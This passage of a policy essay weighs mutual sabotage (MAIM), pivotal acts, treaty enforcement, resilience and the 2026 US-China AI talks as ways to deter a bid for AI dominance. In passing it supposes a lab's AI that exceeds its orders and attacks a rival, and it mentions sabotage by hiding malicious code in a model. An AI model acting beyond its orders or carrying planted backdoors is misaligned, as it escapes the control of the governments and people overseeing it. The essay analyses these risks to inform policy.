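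In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that there is a usable line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without people and a small lead could become an enormous one. They say that in most projections this process takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They say poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

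That last point is fair, but a state that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will feel more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing. The power grid is also an easier case because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas labs already use AI in their research and could hand over the rest of the work gradually.

#### Could it sabotage the project?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country, which could rebuild its data centers, move a training run elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

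Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to bury. Security at most labs is very lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into the race. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, mentions a cheaper method. A saboteur could hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have, and its owners might no longer dare to use it for anything important.

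Iran's strikes on Amazon and the AI break-ins of 2026 support Hendrycks and Khoja on this point. But most of Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere, so sabotage is more likely to delay AI development than to end it. A delay might be enough for MAIM if the two sides used the time to negotiate, but not for a pivotal act.

#### Would it dare?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the victim of sabotage might retaliate. American policy leaves open a nuclear response, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also not realize that they were about to be dominated. Governments treat training a model as ordinary business but would regard a missile attack on a data center as an outrage.

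Rehman and colleagues add that the threat might not work even if the other side believed it. A country that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope it isn't sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare attacks on rivals' technology when tensions are low, and need little persuading. They also expect norms to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A rival that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection and would give others clearer evidence of its intentions.

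Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Current law is closer to their view, because training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that sabotage can start small, which lets a government see how the other side reacts.

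Delaney puts numbers on a slightly different version of the argument:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

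Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. They also give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That wouldn't always mean war, because the United States might continue in better-protected data centers. These are one researcher's guesses, but a one-in-six chance of such a confrontation is alarming for an arrangement meant to keep the peace.

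### Would the target put up with sabotage?

MAIM depends on the target deciding not to retaliate, although Hendrycks and Khoja say it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone identifying the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centers and hide its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. If both countries adopted this policy, the first act of sabotage could start a war.

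A target would be more likely to tolerate sabotage that killed nobody and came from a country willing to limit its own AI. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China crippled American AI while racing ahead itself. If China offered to slow down too, the United States would have something to gain from a deal, and the president could avoid looking weak by saying the slowdown was for safety.

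The attacker in a pivotal act offers no such deal, because it keeps its own AI and wants everyone else to stop for good. But the victim may not know at first which kind of attack it faces. The spoiled training run in Case A could be a warning from a rival that wants to negotiate, or a rehearsal for the attack on twelve sites in Case C. To negotiate, a saboteur would have to give up its deniability and say what would make it stop.

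MAIM also makes a pivotal act harder to deter in one respect. Under MAIM, governments are supposed to tolerate small acts of sabotage, which an attacker could use as practice.

### Enforcement agreed in advance

Hendrycks and Khoja see threats of sabotage as a route to treaties. Rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. Spying and sabotage give them a crude way to do both until inspectors can take over.

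In an essay for TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty that would shut down all large clusters of GPUs and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

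An airstrike under this treaty might destroy the same building as a pivotal act, but the targeted government would have less reason to fear what came next. It would have known the rule and could have avoided the strike by obeying it. It would also know who had attacked and how to prevent another attack. Most importantly, the attackers would have given up the same technology. In the earlier preventive-war example, fighting was worth 0.3 to the victim and peace only 0.1, but peace might be worth 0.4 if everybody's programs had stopped.

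The legal position would depend on whether the target had joined the treaty. A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never agreed to it, so bombing an outsider's data center would be a use of force like Case B unless the UN Security Council had authorized it. Members could consent to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But advance consent doesn't make enforcement likely. In December 2015 the Union announced a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to send it without the government's permission. Burundi refused, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month.

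Vague consent to intervention can make matters worse. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to "take action" if someone overturned Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and its troops are still there. An AI treaty would therefore have to specify who decides that a country has broken the rules, what the others may destroy, and when they must stop.

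Even a carefully written treaty would not make it safe to bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country that had refused to join. Yudkowsky's proposal is most plausible if the United States and China are both members, and each would have to believe it would gain from joining. *Against racing to AGI* argues that both would gain, because even the likely winner of a race would face preventive war and loss of control over its own AI. It adds that one country's decision to race makes others more likely to race too.

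### Limiting the damage

One way governments could make a large war less likely after an attack is to declare beforehand which attacks on AI they would treat as most serious. A public red line against any operation that cuts power to civilians, for example, would have warned the attacker in Case B to stay away from the grid. But attackers may feel free to do anything short of the line, and a government may feel obliged to respond when the line is crossed even if it would rather not.

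Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney notes that they should also be separate from important civilian and military infrastructure. In Case B, the 12 victims died in a blackout, and distance alone wouldn't have saved them if the data center was on the same grid. A remote site with its own power plant would have been safer for everyone nearby, but also a more tempting target, because the attacker could expect a milder response.

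Delaney also suggests that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI labs, because rivals that can see inside a project and disrupt it by hacking have less reason to use missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier to steal the model or carry out a pivotal act.

#### Investigation and compensation

A joint investigation has helped prevent a war between major powers before. In October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, a Russian fleet in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire. Two fishermen died at once, one boat sank, and the British navy prepared for war. Britain and Russia agreed instead to let admirals from five countries investigate. The commission found in February 1905 that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid about £66,000.

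An AI that attacked by mistake would pose a similar problem, and governments could choose the investigators and set their powers in advance. Unlike the victim in Case C, though, the British knew whose ships had fired and did not expect the fleet to return and finish the attack.

States could also agree on compensation in advance. Under a 1972 treaty, a country is liable for damage that its space objects do on the ground, even if it was not at fault and even if a private company launched them from its territory. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half what Canada had asked for. A similar rule for AI would let the victim in Case A claim its losses from the lab's home state without proving that the state had ordered or controlled the sabotage, though the rule would do little for a victim that feared permanent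 domination.

#### Resilience

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. Neither would trust the promise completely, so he combines it with good intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection against attack. A country could scatter and conceal its data centers, defend them and keep spares. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it has each side constantly preparing to attack first, while nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack.

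Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever builds AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience is probably the most useful of these measures against a pivotal act. It lowers the attacker's chance of success, which matters even to an attacker who isn't afraid of punishment, and it lets the victim rebuild instead of fighting. But hidden, heavily protected data centers make it harder for rivals to tell whether someone is making a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that others could see such protection as a drastic escalation. A country can't easily reveal enough to reassure its rivals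 while hiding its data centers well enough to prevent an attack.

Resilience also would not help if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, because it protects AI programs from one another, and he expects the programs themselves to kill everyone.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

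The AI break-ins of summer 2026 gave the United States and China a more urgent reason to talk. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports that Washington mainly wanted to curb cyberattacks by AI, while Beijing wanted access to advanced chips. Under the reported American proposal, labs in both countries would "police themselves" and share information to stop attacks from spreading. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At talks before the summit, the United States also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

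Xi visited the White House later that month. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. More importantly, Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, insisted the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

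In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly worries that countries could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for intentional escalation. But as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

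Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing communication link, set up to reduce nuclear risk, for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in that year's presidential election, but the dispute continued. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

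The new channel would be most useful if a lab's AI had exceeded its orders. The home state could call before the victim had found a suspect, say what it knew and offer help. But the home state can only report what its labs have told it, and OpenAI took 30 days to notify Australia of a breach it had already discovered. The channel would help little if the government had ordered the operation, because that government could stay silent or lie.

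Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could reduce the risk that two AI systems start fighting before either government can deliberate. It would not rule out a unilateral operation to halt rival AI programs, since a president could personally order one without breaking the agreement.
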